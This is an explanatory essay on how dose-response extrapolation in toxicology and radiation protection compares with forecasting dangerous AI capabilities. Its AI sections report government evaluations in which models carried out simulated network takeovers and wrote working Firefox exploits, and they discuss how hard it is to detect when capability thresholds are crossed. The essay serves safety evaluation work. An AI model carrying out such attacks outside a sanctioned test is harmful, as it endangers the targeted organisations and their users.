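# Threshold or gradual onset: dose-response extrapolation and the forecasting of dangerous AI capabilities

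## What does it mean to extrapolate with or without a threshold?

Dose-response extrapolation means estimating how likely an exposure is to cause harm at doses where nobody can observe the harm directly. Regulators of chemicals and radiation depend on it because the doses people encounter in ordinary life are usually far below those at which a study can detect harm. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities face a related problem, because they can test only the models they have but want to know when a stronger one will become dangerous. In both fields, the estimate depends on whether one assumes that the effect begins at a threshold or changes gradually over the whole range.

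Formaldehyde is a typical chemical example. Manufacturers use the gas in resins for plywood and particle board, which release it into indoor air. The review *Identifying an indoor air exposure limit for formaldehyde* describes what it treats as the definitive animal study, in which rats breathed air containing 0, 0.7, 2, 6, 10 or 15 parts per million (ppm) for two years. Nasal tumours appeared only at 6 ppm (1% of the animals), 10 ppm (22%) and 15 ppm (45%). *Re-evaluation of the WHO (2010) formaldehyde indoor air quality guideline* (Nielsen, Larsen and Wolkoff, 2016) puts typical indoor averages in Europe and the United States at 5 to 60 micrograms per cubic metre, or roughly 0.004 to 0.05 ppm. The top dose in the rat study was between 300 and 3,700 times higher. The study tested no doses in the typical indoor range, so it doesn't directly show whether the air in an ordinary flat adds to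 its occupants' risk of cancer.

The AI case comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. The institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Until April 2026, every model failed to finish it. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6 from the US company Anthropic, completed 16 steps on average. Anthropic then announced Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Someone who had tested only the earlier models would have seen every attempt at the full attack fail, and would have had to guess from that record how the next model would perform.

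### Curves with and without a threshold

A dose-response curve relates the amount of an exposure to the probability or size of its effect. The doses for which there are data make up the range of observation, and estimating effects outside that range is extrapolation. According to *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), assessors first document the curve over the observed doses and then estimate the risk at lower doses. The dose at which this extrapolation begins is called the point of departure.

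In a threshold model, doses below some level have no effect. In a gradual, or no-threshold, model, the effect shrinks continuously as the dose falls and reaches zero only when the dose does. The best-known gradual model is the linear no-threshold model (LNT), in which added risk is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Basis for Radiation Protection* (2022), if 100 people each received 100 millisieverts of radiation over a lifetime, about one would develop cancer because of it, and about 42 would develop cancer from other causes. Under LNT, 10,000 people receiving one millisievert each would also suffer about one extra cancer.

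The choice of curve has large consequences even when the data are the same. Take the rat result of 1% at 6 ppm as the point of departure and set aside, for the moment, the differences between rats and people and the statistical margin a regulator would add. Three curves that all pass through that point give these added risks at 0.05 ppm, the upper end of the typical indoor averages:

| Curve | Added risk R at dose d | Added risk at 0.05 ppm |
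|---|---|---|
| Linear no-threshold | R = βd | about 8 in 100,000 |
| Quadratic (gradual, not linear) | R = γd² | about 7 in 10 million |
| Threshold at 2 ppm | R = 0 up to 2 ppm, rising after that | 0 |

The linear and quadratic curves differ here by a factor of 120, even though neither has a threshold. The field's terms can therefore mislead. In its 2005 cancer guidelines, EPA uses "nonlinear" for any curve whose slope is zero at zero dose, including the quadratic curve as well as true threshold models. A "linear" model has to be straight only at very low doses. In the formaldehyde data, a straight line from zero to the 45% tumour rate observed at 15 ppm would predict 18% at 6 ppm, but the researchers found 1%. Assessors therefore fit a curve to the observed range and draw a straight line only from its low end to zero.

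### What stands in for dose and response

A dangerous capability is an AI model's ability to do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as mount a cyberattack or help make biological weapons. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) defines an evaluation as a set of tests that a developer or auditor builds and runs to estimate how dangerous a model is. These tests involve no dose, so to draw a curve, evaluators have to pick some other quantity that increases as models grow stronger, and there are several candidates.

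A developer can know a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and its training compute (the arithmetic operations used to train it) before the model exists. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore recommend compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, though they call it a very imperfect proxy for risk. Loss, the model's error in predicting the next word of a text, is a step closer to what the model can do. It falls smoothly, following a power law, when developers increase parameters, data and compute in the right proportions. Formulas of this kind are known as scaling laws. Forecasting whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a pathogen requires a further curve that links loss to those capabilities.

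Release date is an even cruder measure, but it is popular because everyone knows it. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability, here 80%. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then overshot both trends. The institute adds that the evidence cannot show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. That is unsurprising, because release date is only a proxy for the compute, data and technique that produce capability, and the trend holds only while developers keep accumulating these at the same pace.

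The remaining candidate is a general capability score, which statisticians extract from a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In principle it comes closest to what evaluators want on the axis. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large collection of public benchmark results and found that the scores existing methods extract are often stand-ins for model size. His own method treats capability as depending partly on size, and test results as depending on capability with some measurement error. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling-law method he compared it with. But evaluators can measure even a good score only once the model exists, so to forecast danger they must first predict the next model's score and then predict the danger from that score.

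None of these quantities is as well controlled as the dose in an animal experiment. The experimenter sets the concentration in a rat's cage and holds everything else steady, whereas two models with the same compute can differ in data and training method. The response can also change without a new release. When the institute retested Mythos Preview in a later version, the model finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3.

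Forecasters must also choose which response to measure. Success rate on a task is the easiest. Uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it, is closer to the real concern, which is expected harm, the likelihood of damage combined with its severity. Toxicologists count tumours in rats to learn about cancers in people, so they extrapolate between species as well as between doses. AI forecasters must similarly extrapolate from test results to real-world performance. The institute's simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans in offensive operations and concluded that assessments now probably need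 live defenders, because simpler settings no longer test the agents adequately. Koessler and colleagues regard direct estimates of AI risk as still highly unreliable, and recommend that companies rely mainly on measured capabilities for now.

The choice of which response to measure also affects how abrupt a change looks. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the share of attacks completed rose from zero to three in ten, which looks like a threshold, while the average number of steps completed rose more gradually, from 16 to 22. Much of the dispute over emergent abilities, which are at chance level in smaller models and well above it in larger ones, is about such differences between measures.

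### Down from strong effects, up from weak models

Regulators start from doses where the effect is clear and extrapolate to lower ones. A threshold curve through their point of departure reaches zero risk at some dose above zero, while an LNT line through the same point gives some risk at every dose above zero, so LNT is the more cautious assumption. The National Academies note that people often justify its use in radiation protection as "conservative" for this reason. The label is not quite exact, because a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens would give more risk at low doses than the straight line does. Regulators also have the advantage that the added risk at zero dose is zero by definition, so they are estimating risk between two points.

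AI evaluators extrapolate upwards from models in which a capability is weak or absent, with no known point at the upper end to constrain the curve. If the capability grows gradually, they see partial and occasional successes well before it becomes reliable, and can fit a curve to them. If it appears suddenly, every earlier model fails, just as it would if the capability were never going to appear. A threshold would therefore reassure someone exposed to traces of formaldehyde, but it gives AI evaluators less warning than gradual growth does.

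If risk rises gradually, today's weaker models already carry some of it, so the gradual model is not necessarily reassuring for AI. In early 2026 Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. A single attempt almost never worked, but an attacker willing to spend $4,000 on repeated attempts could still get a working attack. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Mythos Preview about a month later, the model produced working attacks 181 times.

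Those two successes rule out a threshold above Opus 4.6, since the effect there was not zero, but they gave little hint of the 181. For a forecaster, a very steep gradual curve is nearly as bad as a true threshold, and whether the curve ever reaches zero matters less than it does to a toxicologist. Which assumption is cautious depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to release the current model should worry about a gradual curve, because a small risk can remain even when the model fails a handful of tests. The steep curve is the greater concern when estimating how much warning there will be before the next model.

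The measurements also tend to err in opposite directions. EPA aims to protect health, so it accepts estimates that are more likely to overstate a risk than to understate it. An AI evaluation normally gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Passing a test shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it if the testers didn't find the right way to bring it out.

### Two things called a threshold

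So far "threshold" has meant a point on a curve below which there is no effect. In policy, it means a level someone has chosen, above which a rule applies. Either kind can exist without the other, and the two can differ when both exist. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits workers at commercial nuclear facilities to 50 millisieverts a year, although it assumes that radiation has no threshold. For chemicals that EPA believes do have one, the agency often sets the official limit far below it, by taking the highest dose at which a study found no adverse effect and dividing it by 100, which allows a factor of ten for the difference between animals and humans and another ten for differences among humans.

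The debate over formaldehyde shows how easily different meanings of "threshold" can be confused. ProPublica reports that previous administrations of both parties had EPA scientists assume a linear risk for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, including formaldehyde, while industry favoured a method with a threshold. In December 2025 EPA (2025) released a draft in which it bases its risk estimates on sensory irritation and holds that controlling irritation will also protect people against cancer. The draft came with a figure of 0.3 ppm for deciding whether a use of the chemical poses an unreasonable risk, which the occupational-hygiene association AIHA reported under the headline *EPA Proposes Threshold for Formaldehyde Risk* (2025). That figure is a policy limit, but the scientists and the industry have been arguing over a claim about the dose-response curve, namely that cancer needs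 no separate accounting below the limit.

In AI policy, a capability threshold is a line of this kind. A company or a law names an ability and requires safeguards once a model has it. Koessler and colleagues distinguish it from a risk threshold, which states how much likelihood and severity of harm is acceptable, and from the compute thresholds that some laws use to pick out models for attention. A company can draw a capability threshold across a smooth curve, but the curve's shape still affects how and when the company finds out that a model has crossed the threshold.

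Bova and colleagues offer a way to calculate this. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity, which is a strong simplification, and assume that tests for dangers beyond a model's true level always fail. Call the true level y, the policy line y*, and the sensitivity of the tests k, treated here as constant. The probability that testing reveals a crossing is then

1 − exp(−k(y − y*)).

The probability that the tests detect the crossing is zero at the moment it happens, and reaches one half only when the model has passed the line by about 0.69/k. If capability rises slowly, a model can stay slightly over the line for some time without anyone noticing. If capability jumps, y − y*, the distance past the line, becomes large at once. The tests will then almost certainly detect the crossing, but by then the model is well beyond the level at which the safeguards should have been in place.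 A gap in the tests just above the line makes both cases worse, because k is zero there.

Radiation regulators extrapolate down to low doses and AI forecasters extrapolate up to more capable models, so a method can pass between the fields only if it works in both directions. The LNT formula does not, because it draws a straight line down to a known zero, and forecasters have no such fixed point among models that nobody has built. Two procedures transfer better because they don't depend on the direction. Regulators state in advance what they will assume when the evidence runs out, and statisticians can combine several curves, weighted by credibility, instead of picking one. AI evaluators can also test such procedures in a way that radiation regulators mostly cannot. One extra cancer among 42 others is already hard to detect, and at a hundredth of that dose perhaps nobody will ever detect it.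 A forecast about the next AI model can be checked within months, as the institute's February estimate was.

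## Why do the observed data rarely settle the shape of the curve?

The rat study of formaldehyde was consistent with three very different predictions about ordinary indoor air, and most dose-response data are about as inconclusive. Toxicologists have several standard formulas for the curve, which tend to agree where there are data and diverge at lower doses. The amount of testing needed to decide between them soon becomes impractical.

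### The standard formulas

In the formulas below, P is the probability that dose d causes a tumour, excluding tumours that would have appeared anyway. The other letters, except Φ, are constants that statisticians estimate from the data.

| Curve | Formula | Risk as the dose approaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| One-hit | P = 1 − exp(−λd) | proportional to d |
| Multistage | P = 1 − exp(−(λ₁d + λ₂d² + … + λₖdᵏ)) | proportional to d if λ₁ is above zero |
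| Weibull | P = 1 − exp(−βdᵏ) | proportional to dᵏ |
| Log-probit | P = Φ(a + b log d) | falls faster than any power of d |
| Threshold | P = 0 up to dose τ, then 1 − exp(−β(d − τ)) | exactly zero |

*Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships* (Idahosa-Taylor, 2012) explains that the one-hit formula comes from radiation research, where biologists reasoned that a single particle striking DNA could start a cancer. If the number of hits averages λd, the chance of no hit is exp(−λd), and the formula gives the chance of at least one. The multistage curve extends the idea to a cell that must go through k changes before it becomes malignant, with the dose speeding up each change. In the Weibull formula, the exponent k controls the bend. The curve is the one-hit curve at k = 1 and very nearly quadratic at low doses at k = 2.

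The log-probit curve is based on the idea that each animal has its own tolerance and gets a tumour only when the dose exceeds it. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the formula gives the share of animals whose tolerance is below d, provided the logarithms of the tolerances are normally distributed. Idahosa-Taylor groups the curve with the threshold models because of these individual tolerances. But a normal distribution has no lower limit, so the formula gives some risk at every dose above zero, and the curve for the population has no threshold even though every animal has one.

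Real experiments also include tumours that the chemical did not cause. *Bayesian Benchmark Dose Analysis* (Fang, Piegorsch and Barnes, 2014) uses a US test of the industrial solvent cumene, in which lung tumours developed in 4 of 50 unexposed mice and in 31 of 50 mice exposed to 125 ppm, the lowest dose tested. If R(d) is the total tumour rate at dose d, the extra risk is (R(d) − R(0)) / (1 − R(0)), here (0.62 − 0.08) / 0.92, or 59%. So even the dose that gives 10% extra risk is below the lowest dose tested, and finding it takes some extrapolation.

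### Three curves through one point

The usual cancer test has about 50 animals of each sex at each of two or three doses, plus controls. *Comparison of cancer risk estimates based on a variety of risk assessment* (Gold, Gaylor and Slone, 2003) lists the standard doses as the highest that the animals tolerate, half of that and, more recently, a quarter. Toxicologists designed the test to detect carcinogens with few animals, and it does that well, but it gives them little information about the shape of the curve.

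Suppose the highest dose is 10 units and it adds a 10% risk. A straight line, a quadratic curve and a line that starts at a threshold of 2 units can all pass through that point. The table gives the added risk on each curve and, in brackets, the average number of extra tumours in a group of 50.

| Curve | Dose 10 | Dose 5 | Dose 2.5 | Dose 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10% (5) | 5% (2.5) | 2.5% (1.3) | 1 in 10,000 |
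| Quadratic | 10% (5) | 2.5% (1.3) | 0.6% (0.3) | 1 in 10 million |
| Threshold at 2 | 10% (5) | 3.8% (1.9) | 0.6% (0.3) | 0 |

Within the experiment, the curves differ by about one animal per group. A group with no tumours at dose 2.5 would be weak evidence against the linear curve, since the chance of that result is 28% under that curve and 73% under the quadratic and threshold curves. At dose 0.01, the linear curve gives a thousand times the risk of the quadratic curve, and the threshold curve gives no risk. A log-probit curve through the same point, with the shallow slope that the statisticians Mantel and Bryan proposed as a cautious choice, would give a risk of about 9 in a million.

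In its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), EPA warns that goodness of fit alone cannot decide between models that all fit adequately. EPA estimates that a test with about 50 animals per group supports modelling down to an added incidence of 1 to 10%. The common formulas give similar doses for responses as low as 1%, so regulators can agree on a point of departure while disagreeing about the shape of the curve below it. In its newer guidelines for effects other than cancer, EPA no longer assumes that a threshold exists, because a true threshold is so hard to distinguish from a curve that flattens out near zero.

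Data can still exclude some curves. Gold and colleagues include a test of butylated hydroxyanisole, a food preservative, in which no rats in the control group or at the three lowest doses had forestomach tumours. At the next dose 10 of 50 had them, and at the highest all 50 did. The one-hit formula's curve cannot bend sharply enough to fit those results. The formula gave a lower confidence limit of 70 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day for the dose causing 10% extra tumours, while the more flexible multistage formula gave 307. But ruling out the nearly straight one-hit curve doesn't show that the three doses without tumours were harmless.

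### What zero tumours can rule out

If each animal has a probability p of getting a tumour, the chance that none of n animals gets one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 50 animals the exact bound is 5.8%, so each tumour-free group of rats is compatible with a true risk that high. Lowering the bound to one in a million, a level that EPA has used to define a "virtually safe" dose, would take about 3 million animals with no tumours.

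That calculation assumes that tumours never occur without the chemical. When they do, researchers have to pick out the added cases from random variation in the background. Let the background rate be p and the added risk βd. In a group of n people, the standard error of the observed rate is about √(p(1 − p)/n). For the added risk to stand out, it must be some multiple z of this error, which gives

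n = z²p(1 − p) / (βd)².

The number of people a study needs thus grows with the inverse square of the dose. *Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation* (Brenner, Doll and colleagues, 2003) illustrates the rule with a study that needs 500 people to measure the effect of 1,000 millisieverts. It would need 50,000 people at 100 millisieverts and about 5 million at 10. By the same rule, it would need 500 million at one millisievert, more than the population of the United States.

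The BMJ quotes a comparable figure from the National Research Council's *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (2006). Researchers need about 30,000 exposed people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in risk from 10% to 10.5%. The Council's report adds that even the combined data on nuclear workers are consistent with anything from a reduced risk to twice the risk that radiation protection assumes.

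A larger sample reduces random error but not bias. Brenner and colleagues note that doctors may have been more likely to record cancer on the death certificates of atomic-bomb survivors who had been nearer the blast. Such a bias matters little at high doses, but at low doses it can be as large as the effect researchers are looking for. Brenner and colleagues conclude that the human data above roughly 10 to 50 millisieverts could fit a straight line, a curve bending either way, a threshold, or even a protective effect at low doses. The National Academies accept the same possibilities but do not consider them equally plausible.

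### The experiment with 24,000 mice

Ordinary studies at the time could detect increases of 4 to 6% above the background. The US National Center for Toxicological Research tried to measure an increase of 1% with a very large experiment, the ED01 study, named after the effective dose for a 1% response. The centre did not set out to look for a threshold. It assigned 24,192 female mice to 81 treatment groups and fed them 2-acetylaminofluorene, a well-known carcinogen, at 0, 30, 35, 45, 60, 75, 100 or 150 ppm.

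The mice developed liver and bladder tumours, which followed different curves. Liver tumours rose almost in a straight line with dose. Bladder tumours were too rare below 60 ppm for the centre to model how they developed over time, but they rose steeply at higher doses. EPA points out that the two curves cross between a 10% and a 1% response, with bladder tumours more common above the crossing and liver tumours more common below it. Someone who had studied only high doses would therefore have wrongly expected bladder tumours to be the main risk at low doses.

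The centre's summary described the response as nearly linear and dismissed the idea of a threshold. A Society of Toxicology task force re-examined the data and objected mainly that the centre had not properly allowed for when the tumours appeared. The task force found that the bladder curve looked linear when it ignored time, but it saw a threshold at 60 ppm when it included time. The centre's researchers disputed this analysis in *Response to the society of toxicology task force re-examination of the ED01* (Kodell, Gaylor and colleagues, 1983), arguing that the task force had itself handled time badly and that its preferred model fitted the data less well than it had supposed. They also traced the task force's suspicion that low doses protected the bladder to a model that predicted too many tumours in the untreated mice.

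Later readers disagreed about how to plot the data. W. J. Waddell plotted the tumour rate against the logarithm of the dose and reported clear thresholds for both organs. His critics replied that the thresholds were an artefact of the plot. They were right that such a plot can mislead, because a straight line through zero, redrawn against the logarithm of dose, stays close to the horizontal axis for a long way and then climbs steeply, which looks like a threshold. A logarithmic axis also cannot show a dose of zero, so Waddell's method left out the control animals. When Purchase and Auton replotted the data with both axes logarithmic, the bladder threshold was much less evident.

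Purchase and Auton also calculated that the lowest dose group would have needed 27,000 mice, more than the whole experiment contained, for its small change in bladder tumours to be statistically significant. The argument over a bladder threshold was therefore about doses at which even this study had too few animals. The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) described the liver response as linear throughout and the bladder response as curved at high doses but linear at low ones. For the low doses, it relied on a biological argument about cell division. *A general dose-response relationship for chronic chemical and other health stressors* (2019) used the data again to compare rival formulas, because few chemical datasets are rich enough for the purpose.

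Experiments on this scale sometimes narrow the choice. Idahosa-Taylor describes one that fed the carcinogen dibenzo[a,l]pyrene to 40,800 rainbow trout, which are much cheaper to keep than mice and have a background liver cancer rate of only about 0.1%. The researchers could detect an incidence of 0.02%, and showed that liver tumour incidence fell much faster than the dose. Of the nine formulas they tried, three fitted well. Two of these put the dose carrying a one-in-a-million risk at 66 and 186 parts per billion, whereas EPA's default straight line put it at 0.126. The data counted heavily against the straight line within the tested range, but left a nearly threefold gap between the estimates from two good fits. A threshold below the lowest dose with a detectable effect would also have fitted the data.

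### The same arithmetic for AI models

AI evaluators have one advantage over toxicologists: the background rate is often zero. An untreated mouse may develop a liver tumour, but no model completes a 32-step attack on a network by accident, so one success is enough to show that the model can do it. If the true success rate is p, about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The number of attempts needed is therefore inversely proportional to the rate, rather than to its square.

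Even so, a small number of attempts gives only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that fails ten times out of ten may still have a success rate of up to 26%, not far below the 3 in 10 that Claude Mythos Preview achieved on the simulated attack. The later version's 6 in 10 is also weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because two equally able versions would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working Firefox attacks, but if its true success rate was one in 200, evaluators who stopped after 50 attempts would have had a 78% chance of seeing none.

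The inverse-square rule also applies when evaluators measure uplift, because some people would succeed without the model. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task unaided. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, evaluators need nearly 700 people in each of two groups, one with the model and one without. For a rise to 11%, they need nearly 15,000 in each.

More attempts or participants improve the estimate of one model's success rate, but a forecast requires the curve across models, and each model is only one point on it. Suppose that evaluators test models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, that every attempt at a certain attack fails, and that the success rate follows a Weibull curve with compute in place of dose. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate of the next model, trained with 1,000 units.

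| Exponent k of the curve | 50 attempts per model | 500 attempts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (one-hit) | 42% | 5% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 45% |
| 3 | nearly 100% | 99.7% |

Moving one step up in the exponent raises the bound as much as ten times more testing lowers it, and if every test ends in failure, the results provide no information about the exponent. The evaluators could weight the possible exponents by credibility, but they would have to get the weights from somewhere other than these tests.

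The number of tasks also limits what a test can show. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, it may still be able to do up to 14% of tasks of that kind, and repeating the same 20 would not lower that figure. The figure holds only if the 20 are a random sample of what an attacker might attempt, but evaluators usually choose tasks they can build and score.

Evaluators can get more from a record of failures by measuring partial progress, such as the number of steps completed. EPA similarly recommends using early biological changes to extend a chemical's curve below the doses at which tumours appear. The trout researchers tried this by measuring how much of the carcinogen had bound to the fish's DNA. The binding rose with roughly the 1.3 power of the dose and the liver tumours with the 2.3 power, so the binding could not reliably predict the tumour curve. Counts of completed steps could mislead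 evaluators in the same way. The average count may keep rising from model to model while the completion rate stays at zero because no model can do one of the later steps. Once a new model can do that step, completed attacks may appear suddenly.

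## What can biological mechanism say about the existence of a threshold?

When tumour counts don't show whether a curve has a threshold, toxicologists look to biology. If they know a chemical's mode of action, the sequence of key events by which it causes its effect, they can consider what would happen to each event at doses too low to test. Some modes of action suggest a gradual curve and others a threshold.

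### Adding to a process already under way

The best-known argument for gradual curves starts from the fact that people get cancer even without exposure to a new chemical. *Fundamental carcinogenic processes* (Crump, Hoel and colleagues, 1976) set out the mathematics at a time when about one American in five got cancer. If the chemical speeds up a process that already causes some of those cancers, a person exposed to it starts partway up the dose-response curve.

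Suppose that everything else driving the process is equivalent to a background dose D₀ of the chemical, and that people then receive a small extra dose d. Let H(D) be the cancer rate at a total dose D. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth curve near a point by its height and slope there, gives

H(D₀ + d) = H(D₀) + H′(D₀)d + terms in d² and higher powers.

H(D₀) is the background cancer rate and H′(D₀) is the slope of the curve at the background dose. When d is small, d² is much smaller, so the added cancers are very nearly H′(D₀)d, which is proportional to the dose. The rest of the curve can have almost any shape, as long as the slope at D₀ is above zero.

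The effect can be large. The quadratic curve in the earlier example added a risk of 10% at a dose of 10 and 1 in 10 million at a dose of 0.01. If the background is equivalent to a dose of 1, and the curve is rescaled so that 10 extra units still add 10%, the added risk at 0.01 rises to about 1.7 in 100,000. That is about 170 times higher, although the background itself causes cancer in fewer than one person in 1,000. With a background equivalent to a dose of 10 and the same rescaling, the background risk is 3.3% and the added risk at 0.01 is two-thirds of what a straight line would predict.

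Crump and colleagues also calculated how much a straight line from an experimental dose down to zero could overstate the risk in multistage models. If the experimental dose doubles the background rate, the line overstates the risk at low doses by at most 44%, however many changes a cell needs to become malignant. If the dose adds 100 times the background rate, the line can be 22 times too high. They suggested vinyl chloride as a possible example of the second case, because it causes angiosarcoma, a tumour that is otherwise very rare.

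The argument depends on the chemical and the background causes of cancer acting through the same process. In the paper's most general model, the curve is linear at low doses unless every route to cancer that the chemical opens includes at least two steps that never happen without it. The argument also fails if H has a threshold above the background dose, D₀. Crump and colleagues answered that cancer starts in a single cell, so any threshold would belong to the cell, and cells differ. If their thresholds are scattered over a range that includes D₀, some cells will always be close to their thresholds. As evidence of a shared process, they noted that tumours thought to be chemically induced usually look like spontaneous ones. They admitted that this was consistent with a common pathway but did not demonstrate one.

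### Sharp thresholds in people, smooth curves in populations

People's thresholds differ too, and together they can produce a smooth dose-response curve, as animals' tolerances do in the log-probit formula. The table gives the share of people affected in three imaginary populations. Each person stays healthy below their own threshold and becomes ill above it, and the median threshold in each population is 100 units.

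| How thresholds vary | Dose 100 | Dose 50 | Dose 10 | Dose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 200 | 50% | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Lognormally, with two-thirds of people within a factor of 3 of the median | 50% | 26% | 1.8% | 1.4 in 100,000 |
| Evenly from 20 to 180 | 50% | 19% | 0 | 0 |

Between doses of 50 and 100, all three populations respond gradually. Below 50, one population's response falls in a straight line to zero, another's falls much faster than the dose, and the third's has a threshold at 20, the tolerance of that population's most sensitive member. Variation in tolerance therefore smooths the curve, but the risk at low doses depends on the few most sensitive people, whom a study may not include.

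The toxicologist Werner Lutz went further and suggested that as more genes affect sensitivity, the population's curve flattens towards a straight line. In *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* (2011), Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues replied that variation broadens the curve without straightening it. They argued that sensitivity factors usually multiply, so a threefold difference in uptake and a fivefold difference in metabolism together make a 15-fold difference. The product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, as in the table's middle row.

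The lognormal distribution is not a safe choice either, so choosing a distribution of thresholds is no easier than choosing a dose-response curve. In *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk*, Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009) fitted three distributions to 198 datasets on how people's bodies handle chemicals, and the lognormal fitted best in only 38. In one example it nearly coincided with another common distribution, the gamma, over most of the observable range. But at the dose where the lognormal gave a risk of 1 in 100,000, the gamma gave 1 in 100. They added that the theorem about multiplying factors is least accurate in the tails, where the most sensitive people are.

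If background disease occurs because some people are past their thresholds without any exposure, others are probably just short of theirs, and a tiny dose could make them ill. Rhomberg and colleagues objected that this argument requires an unbroken gradation from healthy people to sick ones, whereas doctors usually find that the sick have distinct conditions. They accepted that the argument is plausible for chemicals that damage DNA, because a mutation is all or nothing and a single mutated cell can multiply into a tumour. Most other diseases develop only when many cells fail together, and the body resists small disturbances. They wrote that if the argument held for everything, a millionth of a gram of aspirin would cause internal bleeding in somebody.

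The aspirin example is a strong objection to a universal rule, but there is also broad evidence for gradual curves. White, Cote and colleagues (2008) noted in *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* that studies of large populations exposed to fine particles, ozone, lead and second-hand smoke have generally found no thresholds, including for diseases other than cancer. Rhomberg and colleagues attributed this to measurement error. Researchers often estimate people's exposure from a central monitoring station, which overestimates some people's doses and underestimates others', and so blurs any threshold. Defenders of the workshop's conclusions answered that modern smoothing methods can detect thresholds even when the errors are extreme.

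### Repair, saturation and regrowth

DNA repair can produce a threshold only if it is perfect below some dose. Those who expect thresholds point to the body's defences: cells repair most damage to their DNA, so they could plausibly repair all of a small amount. But if cells repair 99% of the damage at every dose, the remaining 1% is still proportional to dose, and the curve is a straight line with a lower slope. Repair would also have to be perfect while cells are dealing with background damage, which they sometimes fail to repair.

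One way to test whether cells fully repair the damage from small doses is to compare a single large dose with the same total spread over years. If repair is complete, the spread-out dose should do little or no harm. A letter in *The linear no-threshold theory* (Physics Today) cited a 2009 meta-analysis, which suggested that prolonged radiation exposure had a similar or greater effect than a single exposure to the same dose. This counts against perfect repair, at least for small doses of the size people in the meta-analysis received.

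Detoxification offers a different argument, because the enzymes that remove a chemical can handle only so much at once. Let V be their maximum rate of removal and K the concentration at which they work at half that rate. When intake at a rate d balances removal, the concentration in the body is

C = Kd / (V − d).

At 90% of the enzymes' capacity the concentration is 9K, and at 1% it is about 0.01K. Cutting the dose 90-fold therefore cuts the concentration almost 900-fold, and a straight line from the higher dose to zero would overstate the concentration at the lower dose about tenfold. But any dose above zero still produces some concentration, and at low doses the concentration is proportional to the dose. Saturation is therefore a reason to expect a lower slope at low doses, but not a threshold. A threshold would need a more complete defence, such as a protective substance that captures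 every toxic molecule until it runs out. To establish that, toxicologists would have to measure what reaches the tissue at low doses as well as high ones.

The case for a threshold is stronger when tumours result only from cell death and regrowth. Some chemicals do not damage DNA directly but kill cells at high doses. The surviving cells divide to replace the dead ones, and each division is another chance for a mutation. A dose too low to kill cells would cause no regrowth and no extra tumours. EPA accepted broadly this reasoning for chloroform. Toxicologists who make this argument have to show that tumours appear only at doses that kill cells and that the chemical does not cause cancer in any other way. They also need a reason to think that cell death itself has a threshold.

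In *Bogen's Critique of Linear‐No‐Threshold Default Assumptions*, Crump (2017) argued that dose-response data cannot distinguish a threshold from a curve that is linear at low doses, even for chemicals that act by killing cells. Bogen (2017) replied in *Linear‐No‐Threshold Default Assumptions are Unwarranted for Cytotoxic Endpoints* with a biological argument rather than curve-fitting. He described two well-studied molecular switches that trigger the effects of such chemicals and are ultrasensitive, meaning they go from almost no response to almost full response over a narrow range of doses.

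A simple formula for a steep switch shows what divides them. Let the probability of a response be D¹⁰ / (1 + D¹⁰), where D is the total dose, measured in units of the dose at which half of people respond. At a tenth of that dose the probability is 1 in 10 billion, which is in practice a threshold. But if background exposure already triggers the response in 1% of people, raising the total dose by 1% produces about 10% more cases. Steepness therefore makes a small added dose harmless when the background is low, but more harmful when the background is already near the switch. A toxicologist who has found such a switch still has to find out whether existing cases of the disease arise through it.

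### Benefit at low doses

Hormesis is a benefit at low doses from an agent that is harmful at high ones. The usual explanation is that a little damage stimulates repair and other defences, which also remove some of the background damage. If they remove more than the dose causes, the disease rate falls below its background level before rising again at higher doses. The slope in the Taylor expansion is then negative at the background dose, which Crump and colleagues ruled out by assuming that a higher dose never lowers the cancer rate. Hormesis would also imply a threshold for net harm, at the dose where the rate returns to its background level.

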